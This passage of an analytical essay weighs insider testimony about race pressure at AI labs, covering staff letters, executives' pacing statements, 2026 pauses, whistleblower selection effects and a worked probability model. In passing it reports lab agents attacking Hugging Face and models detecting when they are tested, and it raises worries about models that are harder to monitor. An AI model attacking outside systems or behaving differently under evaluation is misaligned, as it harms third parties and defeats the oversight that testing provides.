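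### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

A letter signed by a much higher share of staff can be just as hard to interpret. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees (over 90%) signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought him back.

Press reports described two pressures that had little to do with whether the board was right. Employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. Some staff also felt pressure from colleagues to sign. By the time nine out of ten people have signed a letter like this, anyone who holds out has to explain why, probably to a future manager. Even Ilya Sutskever signed, days after voting as a director to fire Altman. (He later signed the pacing statement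 as well.)

The 2023 letter therefore showed that OpenAI's staff could act together and that the board couldn't run the company without them, but not that 700 people had considered and rejected the board's reasons, especially as the board had barely explained them.

Comparing the two letters by percentage would be a mistake, because the employees in 2023 had an urgent personal stake in the outcome and were threatening their own directors. A commenter on thezvi's article argued that this was why the 2023 letter worked, and doubted that a petition to the US government would. The pacing statement contained no threat to resign and no demands on employers. Nothing at work depended on it, so an employee could agree with it completely and still not get round to signing.

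### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Earlier in 2026, employees of rival labs had signed another joint letter, about military uses of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees asked their employers to refuse the same uses, while the two companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

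The signatories accused officials of playing the labs against one another: "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." This is a claim about the intentions of government negotiators, whom few of the thousand signatories can have met. But the reported negotiations make it plausible, because a lab that expects its rival to accept the contract gains little by refusing it.

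The letter concerned limits on how customers use a model, so it isn't evidence that anyone hurried. It is relevant because the signatories thought that fear of a rival could make a company abandon a safeguard it would otherwise keep. They also thought that playing on that fear would work only if each company's staff didn't know where the others stood. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the pacing statement, which he thought would help establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. If employees at each lab wrongly believe that everyone else wants to go faster, they can learn otherwise from a public list of signatories.

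### What the chief executives said

On the day the pacing statement appeared, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so society could adapt. He added that the labs would have to do this without it feeling like regulatory capture or "collusion among the frontier labs", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

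His worry about collusion suggests another reason to involve the government. A private agreement between competitors to develop products more slowly might break antitrust law, so a lab willing to slow down with its rivals could still want official permission. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) noted the same obstacle when Altman told his staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with other labs.

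Amodei made the fullest case in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), reported that Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this.

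The difference between that commitment and the other proposals is probably a fair indication of where Amodei felt the pressure. A lab that lets evaluators in gives up some privacy and staff time, but it doesn't have to delay a model by much. A lab needs a partner to coordinate on pace, though it can always slow down by itself first.

Altman soon went further than the July signatories. In a statement reported in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said labs did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start earning the public's confidence. He accepted that pacing meant going more slowly than might otherwise be possible, and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". As an example, he cited the safety cases OpenAI now prepares before major reinforcement learning runs.

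Chief executives know better than almost anyone whether rivals influence their decisions, so their agreement that competition affects the pace of development deserves more weight than an engineer's impression. But it is also convenient for them, because a leader who blames the race for his company's speed shares the responsibility with everyone else in it. In these statements, neither man said that he had hurried a particular launch because of a rival, which would have been a much more damaging admission.

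Outsiders soon described the hurry as an established fact. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote of the labs' "rush to build highly capable AI systems" and urged the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe. The letter shows how persuasive the insiders had been, but it doesn't corroborate their claims, because the lawmakers were reacting to what the labs and their staff had already made public.

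### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work during 2026, which is evidence against the claim that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

Accounts of OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face breach differ. Axios reports that Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, while The Straits Times says OpenAI paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its test environments. The difference matters because a lab that suspends some tests but keeps training doesn't fall far behind its competitors. Rebecca Bellan, a TechCrunch reporter, told CBS News that week that OpenAI "has not actually slowed down the pace". The two-week pause in part of its training and the September delay to its most powerful models came later.

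Anthropic held back its Mythos model, and in November it postponed its next pretraining run.

Some other delays in 2026 don't belong on this list because the government imposed them, so they don't show that the companies would have resisted competition on their own. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities.

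The voluntary pauses refute the claim that labs can never slow down without an agreement, but they are weaker evidence of how much a lab would sacrifice. Two weeks is a small part of a lead of several months, and OpenAI could hardly have carried on as normal after its agents had attacked another company. Customers, regulators and its own staff would have objected, so pausing may have been the best commercial choice as well as the safest. Anthropic's decision in November is a better test because, by Amodei's account, no security incident prompted it. But Anthropic's main rival had recently delayed training too, so waiting put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it would have a year earlier.

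The pauses are also compatible with the reports about GPT-4o. OpenAI stopped work in 2026 after its models had visibly done something dangerous. In May 2024, the safety teams reportedly pleaded with Mira Murati for more time to keep looking for problems, but they had no alarming result to show her, and OpenAI kept the launch date.

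## Who speaks and who stays silent

OpenAI's safety teams reportedly pleaded with Murati for more time before the release of GPT-4o, and the public knows this because somebody told reporters. If she had postponed the release, or if everyone involved had kept quiet, outsiders would probably never have heard about the request. Any account of haste at a lab depends on choices by managers, employees and journalists. These choices can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people who speak differ from those who don't.

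Insider accounts can understate or overstate race pressure. Fear and contracts keep some staff from describing pressure that exists, while staff who were already worried about AI, and reporters looking for a warning, can make it seem more common than it is.

### From a shortened test to a headline

Suppose a manager cuts a safety evaluation from three weeks to one because a rival is about to launch. The public will hear about it only if an employee notices the cut, is bothered by it and tells someone outside the lab, and a journalist finds the story worth publishing.

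Whether employees mind a shortened test depends partly on whom the lab hired. Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, which relays earlier reporting by Axios. Candidates can guess the right answer, but if the question does select people who put safety first, Anthropic's staff will be quicker to object to a shortened test than staff elsewhere. Anthropic could then produce more complaints than other labs even if it shortened fewer tests. The question could also select people who trust the company's motives, and Zarkesh described how that trust can make staying ahead feel like a duty.

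Most employees never see a test plan. Technical staff made up only 56% of Anthropic's workforce after a year in which sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which summarises a report by the Anthropic Institute. Many employees are also new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) cites an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been there roughly nine months. If he is right, about half of the staff in November 2026 joined just before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February, or later, and can't say from experience how the company worked under it.

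Automation may reduce the number of witnesses further. Financial Express reports that by August 2026, AI agents in Anthropic's research organisations were working about 19 hours for every hour a person worked. If an agent runs an evaluation overnight, perhaps only one person knows that the team had planned a longer one.

An employee who does see testing cut short will often object inside the company first. If the manager allows more time, the evaluators have nothing to complain about in public. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches for the safety teams, but Fortune reported this only because it was covering a launch she didn't delay. The public therefore hears more about refused requests than granted ones, which makes a lab look worse than it is. But some employees expect a refusal and never ask, so there is no request to leak.

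People who resign are probably less happy with the company than those who stay, so their accounts are likely to be more negative than the average employee's. They also no longer see what happens inside the lab, so they may describe a problem it has since fixed. Current employees can confirm or correct those accounts if they are willing to speak. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) notes that Hubinger did so the day after Coxon resigned. He might not have written the same thing that week if Coxon had stayed.

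The speaking rate is the share of people in a given position who go public with what they know or believe. Confidentiality duties lower it, as OpenAI's exit agreements did until May 2024, and whistleblower laws do little to raise it when a hurried release breaks no rule. Contracts are most likely to suppress the most useful testimony. A colleague can write that the industry is racing without disclosing anything confidential, but an evaluator who reveals that a team planned 21 days of tests and got ten has disclosed a company secret that only a few people could have known.

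Journalists then choose among the people who are willing to talk. They rarely quote a tester who thinks ten days were enough, although the Washington Post did quote an OpenAI representative who said the week of tests on GPT-4o was sufficient. Timing also affects coverage. State of AI centered its article on Anthropic having to describe its risks to investors three weeks after Coxon resigned. Fewer outlets might have covered him if he had left in a quieter month. Reporters also find new sources through existing ones, who tend to introduce them to like-minded colleagues.

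### Two versions of a lab with 2,000 staff

A hypothetical example shows how much these filters can hide. Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, and the share who have seen it cut safety work because of a rival is 30% in World A and 3% in World B. In both worlds, 1% of these witnesses say publicly that the lab is racing. Another 0.2% of the remaining staff say the same because they have heard it from colleagues or inferred it from the mood.

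In World A, 6 of the 600 witnesses and 2.8 of the 1,400 other staff can be expected to speak, for a total of 8.8. In World B, the expected numbers are 0.6 of the 60 witnesses and 3.88 of the 1,940 others, for a total of about 4.5. Shortened safety work is ten times as common in World A, but only about twice as many people speak publicly.

If people decide independently whether to speak, and few do, the number of speakers roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is *m*, the chance that nobody speaks is e<sup>−*m*</sup>. The chance of at least one speaker is 1 − e<sup>−8.8</sup> = 99.98% in World A and 1 − e<sup>−4.48</sup> = 98.9% in World B. At least one resignation post about a race is almost certain in either world, so seeing one is very weak evidence for World A over World B. Even seven speakers are only about 1.5 times as likely in World A as in World B.

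| | World A | World B | World B with both speaking rates doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who have seen safety work cut for a rival | 600 | 60 | 60 |
| Expected speakers who saw it | 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Expected speakers who didn't | 2.8 | 3.88 | 7.76 |
| Expected speakers in total | 8.8 | 4.48 | 8.96 |
| Chance of at least one speaker | 99.98% | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| Chance that at least three witnesses speak | 94% | 2.3% | 12% |

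If both speaking rates double in World B, the public hears slightly more voices than in World A. Rates could easily change that much. One person then working at Google DeepMind signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, and 199 people from DeepMind and other parts of Google signed the pacing statement in 2026. The later statement was much safer to sign, so the increase doesn't mean that conditions there had become 199 times worse.

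The total number of speakers is a poor guide because it mixes people who saw something with people who didn't. Among witnesses alone, the tenfold difference remains, with 6 expected speakers in World A and 0.6 in World B. Witnesses make up about two in three speakers in World A, compared with about one in seven in World B.

Readers can't see who is a witness, but checkable details help them guess. A speaker who names the model, the number of days planned and the tests the team dropped has probably seen the schedule or talked to someone who has. Others can also check the account against records. If at least three witnesses come forward with details that hold up, World A is far more likely, even if the speaking rates in World B have doubled.

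A single confirmed account favours World A by only about two to one, because the chance that at least one witness speaks is 99.8% in World A and 45% in World B. The account settles whether the lab cut that particular test, which is often what a regulator wants to know, but not how often the lab does such things.

The model treats each person's decision to speak as independent, but in practice one resignation encourages another and colleagues go to the same reporter together. Eight people who tested o3 may have been describing a single shortened evaluation, so counting separate events is safer than counting speakers. The model also assumes that witnesses are five times as likely to speak as everyone else. If strict contracts lowered the witnesses' rate to 0.2%, we would expect four speakers in either world, and the number of speakers would not help distinguish the two.

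### Thirty famous whistleblowers

It is hard to measure how often employees who see a problem speak up, because those who say nothing usually leave no trace. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 cases of people who did speak, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases cover 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy, and run from 1978 to 2020, so they all predate the disputes at AI labs.

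The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. When the evidence was unclear they left the field open, so they often give a range. They found retaliation in 57–67% of cases, meaning it definitely happened in 17 and might have happened in three more. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and 43–57% suffered career damage.

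These figures are alarming, but they don't measure the risk to a lab employee who is thinking of speaking. Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only successful and well-known cases. A list of notable whistleblowers is unlikely to include an engineer who told the board about a problem, saw it fixed and kept her job, or one who gave up after a manager ignored him. Retaliation probably also helps to make a case famous, because a dismissal is more newsworthy than a letter of thanks. The true rate of retaliation against ordinary whistleblowers could therefore be lower, but it could also be higher, since an employer may hesitate to punish someone whose name is in the newspapers.

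Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) sought anonymity, and two of those four lost it. Beri and Baker think the 13% is low partly because reporters and readers prefer a named hero, so anonymous cases seldom become famous. They also suspect that stress led some people to overlook the advantages of staying anonymous. Because a list of famous cases can't show how common anonymity is, the 13% isn't evidence that AI insiders, who often speak anonymously, are unusually timid or have unusually weak stories.

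The study is more useful on whom whistleblowers tell first and last. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to someone outside. Beri and Baker say that other research, which didn't rely on famous cases, found the same shift from internal to external reporting. If AI insiders behave similarly, a public statement often comes at the end of a dispute that began with emails to a manager. Those emails would be better evidence than the statement, because the employee wrote them before giving up on the company, and the company has copies.

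The famous whistleblowers also knew more than AI insiders usually do. At least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing they reported, whereas an evaluator who loses two weeks of testing may not know why. So accounts from AI labs will tend to be less complete than those in the sample, even when the speakers are just as honest.

A raw number of complaints can mean little. According to the paper, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Many of the other tips may have been accurate, since an award depends on the SEC collecting a penalty. But nobody could estimate the amount of securities fraud in America from the number of tips alone.

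### Anthropic's reported 1% attrition

If most public testimony comes from people who leave, a lab that few people leave will produce little of it. Anthropic had "regrettable attrition" of 1% over the 12 months through September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, a blog that attributes the figure to the company's filing for its share offering. The blog also says Anthropic credits its culture for the low rate.

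*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi (thezvi), cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the filing, and 1% of that would be 53 people. If Anthropic used its average headcount over the year instead, 1% would be fewer people, because the company was growing fast.

The meaning of the 1% figure depends on the word "regrettable", which Freedom Bunker doesn't define. Personnel departments generally use it for departures of people the company wanted to keep, not those it dismissed or was content to lose, but companies draw the line in different places. A manager might well not regret losing a researcher who had spent months objecting to launch dates. In that case the figure would leave out the people with the most to say about haste. Anyone citing the 1% as evidence of a contented staff needs Anthropic's definition and the total number of departures.

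A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits, so the figure deserves more trust than a claim on a recruitment page. But it is still the company's own number, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that no regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate.

Low attrition has possible explanations other than contentment. Andrew Benson, who runs a firm that tracks shares in private companies, told CNN that Anthropic's staff don't want to leave because they understand what it would cost them, according to Tiền Phong's Vietnamese article *Mỹ*. Short tenure may also play a part. Someone who joined in the spring has had little time to become disillusioned, although Coxon became disillusioned in four months.

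Three people who left Anthropic that year gave public reasons: Sharma in February, Zarkesh around the end of August and Coxon in September. If they were among 53 people the company regretted losing, at least one in 18 of that group spoke publicly, well above the 1% in the invented example. Only Coxon and Zarkesh wrote about a race, and neither described a shortened test. The other 50 or so may have had nothing to report, or they may have decided that speaking out wasn't worth the trouble.

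### Why so many of the witnesses come from OpenAI

Eleven of the thirteen people who signed the Right to Warn letter were current or former OpenAI employees. So were the sources for the disputes over GPT-4o and the Superalignment team's computing power, and at least some of those for o3. Google's staff gave a detailed account of Bard, but most public statements by former DeepMind researchers are more general. Harris's first-hand evidence about Meta concerned social media. xAI was missing from the pacing statement, and SpaceXAI did not attend the New York hearing. None of the letter's signatories or the four witnesses at the 2024 Senate hearing came from a Chinese lab.

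This could mean that OpenAI hurries more than the other labs, or that its staff have had more opportunities and reasons to talk. The failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023 left people with grievances, Musk's lawsuit put former staff under oath, and ChatGPT's success gave reporters a strong incentive to find sources there.

One disclosure may also lead to others. In at least 67% of Beri and Baker's cases, the organisation had already faced another whistleblower, and in at least 53% it faced a further one later. These organisations may have had persistent problems, or employees may have learned from the earlier case which reporter or lawyer to call. Most were also very large, so several whistleblowers over the decades would be unsurprising. All three explanations could apply to an AI lab, but only persistent problems would mean the lab behaves worse than its rivals.

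Pay and contracts may keep people quiet at other labs. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that Anthropic's rivals were trying to keep their best researchers with "sky-high pay and strict noncompetes". A noncompete stops a departing employee from joining a competitor for a period. It doesn't forbid criticism, but it makes leaving harder, and when fewer people leave, fewer feel free to talk. This can't fully explain the difference between OpenAI and DeepMind, because both were losing engineers.

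Chinese labs are even harder to judge from outside. Their staff work under different laws and have less reason to think an American reporter or senator could protect them. English-language journalists presumably also have fewer contacts there.

The two-worlds example shows how much the meaning of silence depends on the speaking rate. At the original rates, silence would be about 75 times as likely in World B, where 3% of staff have seen safety work cut, as in World A, where 30% have. Silence would then be strong evidence of a careful lab. But if fear, contracts or distance make everyone a tenth as likely to speak, the expected number of speakers falls to 0.88 in World A and 0.45 in World B, and the chance of complete silence rises to 41% and 64%. Silence is then only about 1.5 times as likely in World B, so it is weak evidence that a lab is careful.

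Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) took the pacing statement to show that Anthropic's main concern, that AI is moving too fast for industry or government to control, is "increasingly shared" across the competing labs. Some of the Google and Meta staff who signed it had presumably been worried before July without saying so publicly, though they may not have lost any testing time.

When employees stay silent, documents that a company must publish can provide some of the missing evidence. Zvi reads Anthropic's share-offering filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. No employee had to resign to make that claim public. But the filing was written for investors, and companies tend to list every risk they can think of in such filings so that nobody can later complain that they weren't warned. The claim also doesn't establish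 that Anthropic rushed any test.

### Boeing's survey of undue pressure

A survey avoids some of these problems because the organisers choose whom to ask instead of waiting for volunteers. Boeing ran one in November 2016, about two years before the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, delegates some of the certification of new aircraft to Boeing employees (Claims Journal, 2020). They approve designs on the regulator's behalf while Boeing pays them and sets their deadlines. Evaluators at an AI lab face a similar conflict, because their employer decides both how long the tests last and when the product goes on sale.

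Boeing's internal survey asked employees about undue pressure from managers over safety-related approvals. DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the House investigation into the MAX, told colleagues that 39% of respondents perceived such pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe*, citing the Wall Street Journal, had earlier reported the first figure as about one in three. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's 2020 *Final Committee Report* covers the survey in its chapter on production pressure.

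More than 80% of respondents were also confident that they could raise concerns about undue pressure, according to Business Insider. If 39% felt pressure, then at least 19% of respondents both felt it and were confident they could raise concerns, which is about half of those who felt pressure. An accurate article based on interviews with a few frightened engineers could miss this overlap.

Business Insider reports that respondents named workload and schedule as major causes. That makes the survey good evidence of schedule pressure at Boeing, but much weaker evidence of race pressure, even though Boeing was competing with Airbus at the time. The percentages can't show how many approvals were wrong. The survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, so the 39% isn't a figure for the 737 MAX.

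The percentages also describe only the people who answered. Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees, 400 reply, and 156 of those (39%) report pressure. The true share could be anywhere from 15.6%, if nobody else felt pressure, to 75.6%, if everybody else did. With 900 replies and the same 39%, the range would shrink to 35.1% to 45.1%. People who fear the consequences of complaining may be less likely to fill in a form from their employer, which would make the result too low. Angry people may be more likely to fill it in, which would make the result too high.

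The survey measured opinion among far more people than a reporter could have interviewed, but the public learned of it only because one of them decided to leak it. Bloomberg reports that Boeing didn't include the results in the documents it formally gave Congress, and that an individual handed them over. In July 2020 the committee also had to ask the FAA for the results of a December 2019 survey, in which the agency had asked its own employees how they felt about delegating work to Boeing, according to Claims Journal.

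### What a survey of lab staff could ask

The public accounts of haste over GPT-4o, o3 and Bard all rest on people who came forward or whom reporters found. A random survey would distinguish the two invented worlds much more easily. If researchers picked 200 of the 2,000 employees at random and all of them answered truthfully, about 60 would report a cut made because of a rival in World A, compared with about 6 in World B. So large a difference is very unlikely to be chance, and it wouldn't depend on how brave the employees were.

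Labs already have the means to do this. For its report on how AI is changing employment at the company, the Anthropic Institute combined staff surveys with personnel records and interviews with 17 employees, according to Financial Express. Around a third of the machine learning managers surveyed said they were hiring less because of AI. A lab could also ask its evaluators how many days they planned for their last set of tests, how many they got and which tests they dropped.

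To learn about motive, it would be better for researchers to ask employees who told them why the date was fixed, and what reason that person gave. Most of the answers would still be hearsay, but researchers could compare what evaluators had heard with what the people who set the date said. A broader question such as "Does competition put pressure on safety?" is less useful because anyone who follows the news will say yes.

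Staff may be franker with an outsider than with their employer. Homewood and colleagues cite auditing research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about compliance problems they haven't shared with senior management. An outsider could follow up a survey with interviews, but can't guarantee anonymity if only eight people worked on an evaluation and one of them describes it in detail. Researchers could combine answers from several teams or labs before publishing them, but this would remove the details that make an account checkable.

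The lab would also have to commit in advance to publishing the results, whatever they were. Otherwise companies will release only good figures, and outsiders will again have to wait for someone to leak the bad ones.

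## What those who speak stand to gain or lose

Until a lab commits to a survey of that kind, the public depends on people who chose to speak, many of whom had money or a career at stake or were involved in a dispute. The executives and employees who defend the labs have similar interests.

A speaker's motive shows which parts of a claim need support from someone who doesn't share that motive, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose an evaluator who has lost her job at a lab says that she had four days for a test, that her manager wanted to beat a rival, and that the lab dismissed her for objecting. Her anger is little reason to doubt the four days, because her whole team knows the figure and could soon contradict a false one. It is a better reason to doubt what she says about the manager, because she had to guess what he was thinking and her anger may make that guess less fair. An email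 from the manager could support that part of her account, as could a colleague who liked him.

### Fear of catastrophe

Many people who warn about a race are plainly frightened. The Pioneer's *Anthropic researcher quits, says AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon, when he resigned from Anthropic, told the Wall Street Journal that researchers at the labs increasingly describe the present as "crunchtime", and that things could be "out of control" by the end of 2027.

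Fear affects how people judge a deadline. Suppose two evaluators each have ten days to test the same model. If one thinks a missed danger would embarrass the company and the other thinks it could kill everyone, the second is much more likely to call the schedule reckless, although both would report the same number of days. A frightened witness may also be quicker to blame a race for a launch date that was chosen for another reason. So words like "rushed" need checking against a list of the tests the team dropped.

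On the other hand, people may be frightened because of what they saw at work. Coxon told Mills that models detecting when someone is testing them used to be science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If that is right, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe, and ten days really may be too few. Dismissing every frightened witness would risk dismissing those who had seen the most worrying results.

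### Money given up and money kept

Coxon gave up Anthropic shares that would have started vesting around early November, shortly before the company's stock began trading. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and might profit if Anthropic, its main rival, lost customers. But he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said that many people at OpenAI took the danger less seriously, so protecting his investment seems an unlikely motive.

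Mills contrasts Coxon with researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Their sacrifice was smaller, but vested shares are more often a reason to keep quiet than to speak, since criticism that lowers the share price costs the critic money. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, about Mrinank Sharma's resignation, joked that "maybe his stocks just vested or something" but offered no evidence for this. Vested shares would explain how he could afford to leave and study poetry, but not why he wrote that the world was in peril.

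Former OpenAI employees who own shares have a further reason to be careful. The company promised in 2024 not to cancel vested equity, but the pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote that in July 2025 it could still forbid holders to sell it. Criticism of OpenAI from these shareholders is a statement against interest, which is more credible because it puts the speaker's own money at risk. Praise from them needs more support. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth for the freedom to criticise, which showed that he wasn't choosing his words to protect his money.

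### Later careers

A public warning can make someone famous, and fame can lead to a job. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI for about a year before the company dismissed him. According to Fortune (2025), two months later he published a manifesto on the future of AI, which went viral, and he then turned it into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. He now profits if his forecast of rapid progress is right, and perhaps also if other investors merely believe it. This is a reason to look for other support for his claims about how fast AI is advancing. His financial stake has little bearing on his complaints about OpenAI's security, which he made inside the company before the fund existed.

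Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. He has a reason to be accurate, because a forecaster's reputation suffers when his predictions fail. But a group that predicts upheaval will probably attract attention and donations more easily when people are alarmed.

Jan Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, so he soon had an interest in his old employer looking careless. That is a reason to give somewhat less weight to his judgement that safety had "taken a backseat" to products. It matters much less for his complaint about computing power, because half a dozen other people told Fortune the same thing.

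People also move in the other direction. VKTR reports that Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, went from Anthropic to OpenAI around the time Sharma resigned, and that two other Anthropic researchers left to "start something new". Anyone who hopes to stay in a small industry has a reason to leave politely, so a friendly farewell is weak evidence that all was well. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he was leaving the AI industry entirely, so the prospect of a job at a rival lab is unlikely to have motivated his warning.

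### A competitor's lawsuit

When Elon Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024, the company replied that he had known about and supported its for-profit plans. It also noted that he was a direct competitor through his start-up xAI, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. xAI did compete with OpenAI, so a ruling that weakened OpenAI would have helped Musk's business.

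Musk's commercial interest doesn't automatically extend to the witnesses. A former employee such as Rosie Campbell, who testified at the trial in 2026, gains nothing obvious if xAI sells more subscriptions. The selection of witnesses and questions is more likely to distort the testimony, because a competitor's lawyers look for people with damaging stories and don't ask them about the launches that went well. OpenAI's lawyers, however, could cross-examine those people and call others. Claims that come only from Musk's side, such as his lawyer's contention that GPT-4 Turbo skipped a safety review, need the most support. OpenAI could answer that claim by producing the review, but not by pointing out that Musk is a rival.

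### Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, broke the news in April 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. It wasn't clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team, gave his side on a podcast that June.

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the employee's account. He wrote an internal memo saying that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing its models and research secrets. Colleagues and some of the company's leaders mostly told him it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent it to a couple of board members. He said the board then "hassled leadership about security" and OpenAI's HR department gave him an official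 warning.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner several months later, over a different document. He had sent some ideas about preparedness, safety and security to three outside researchers for feedback. He says he had removed the sensitive parts and that such sharing was normal at the time. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028, which he considered public knowledge. By his account, the company told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning. He says a lawyer had also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

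OpenAI disputes the reason given for Aschenbrenner's departure. A spokesperson said the company appreciated his concerns but "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. In a similar statement to Business Insider, quoted by NDTV, OpenAI added that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. Zvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that the story looked bad for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but noted that readers had heard only one side.

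The two sides also seem to disagree about the order of events. CryptoSlate quotes OpenAI as saying it dealt with the incident, and told the board about it, before Aschenbrenner joined. Digital Trends dates that disclosure to April 2023. If Aschenbrenner meant the same incident, it can't have happened a few weeks after he wrote a memo as an employee. He may have misremembered, or he and OpenAI may mean different incidents. The dates on the memo, the HR warning and the incident report would settle the matter.

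Aschenbrenner has an obvious interest in believing that OpenAI fired him for his honesty, and OpenAI has an equal interest in denying it, so neither side's word is enough to establish why he lost his job. His claim that security was weak has better support, because a hacker did get in and William Saunders later told the Senate that hundreds of engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models. But Aschenbrenner didn't say in this account that OpenAI had neglected security to keep up with a rival, so even if everything he said is true, his case adds little evidence of race pressure.

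### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI later fired the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in simultaneous meetings. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Its security officers had examined their personal phones a week earlier and found that some of their chats with him on the messaging app Signal deleted automatically. All three deny sharing any confidential information, and Greenblatt denies passing any to reporters.

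OpenAI said its decisions to fire three safety researchers "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. Korbak, one of the three, believes they were. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he says the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. He had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

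OpenAI gave each researcher a different reason, and Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who campaigns for more pressure on AI companies, thought this meant the reasons were probably a pretext. That isn't conclusive, because one investigation can uncover several kinds of misconduct, and a company might hold simultaneous meetings so that nobody can warn the others. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the breach of trust was, so outsiders can't check its account.

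Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", in a post quoted by The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. He probably wouldn't have suggested that if he cared only about looking like a martyr. He had earlier written that OpenAI fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. That claim needs more support than anything else he said, because it is about executives' motives and he made it just after they dismissed him.

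Whether the researchers bear a grudge hardly matters when judging their technical worry, because OpenAI agrees with them about it. They had warned colleagues that new designs could make models more capable but harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has raised concerns about an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor, and the company accepts that preventing this requires a commitment from every lab, including itself.

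### The charge that warnings are marketing

Huamani (2026) notes in *'Gambling with our lives'* that AI companies have sometimes publicised the dangers of their own technology, which sceptics see as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. Coxon anticipated this charge and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt".

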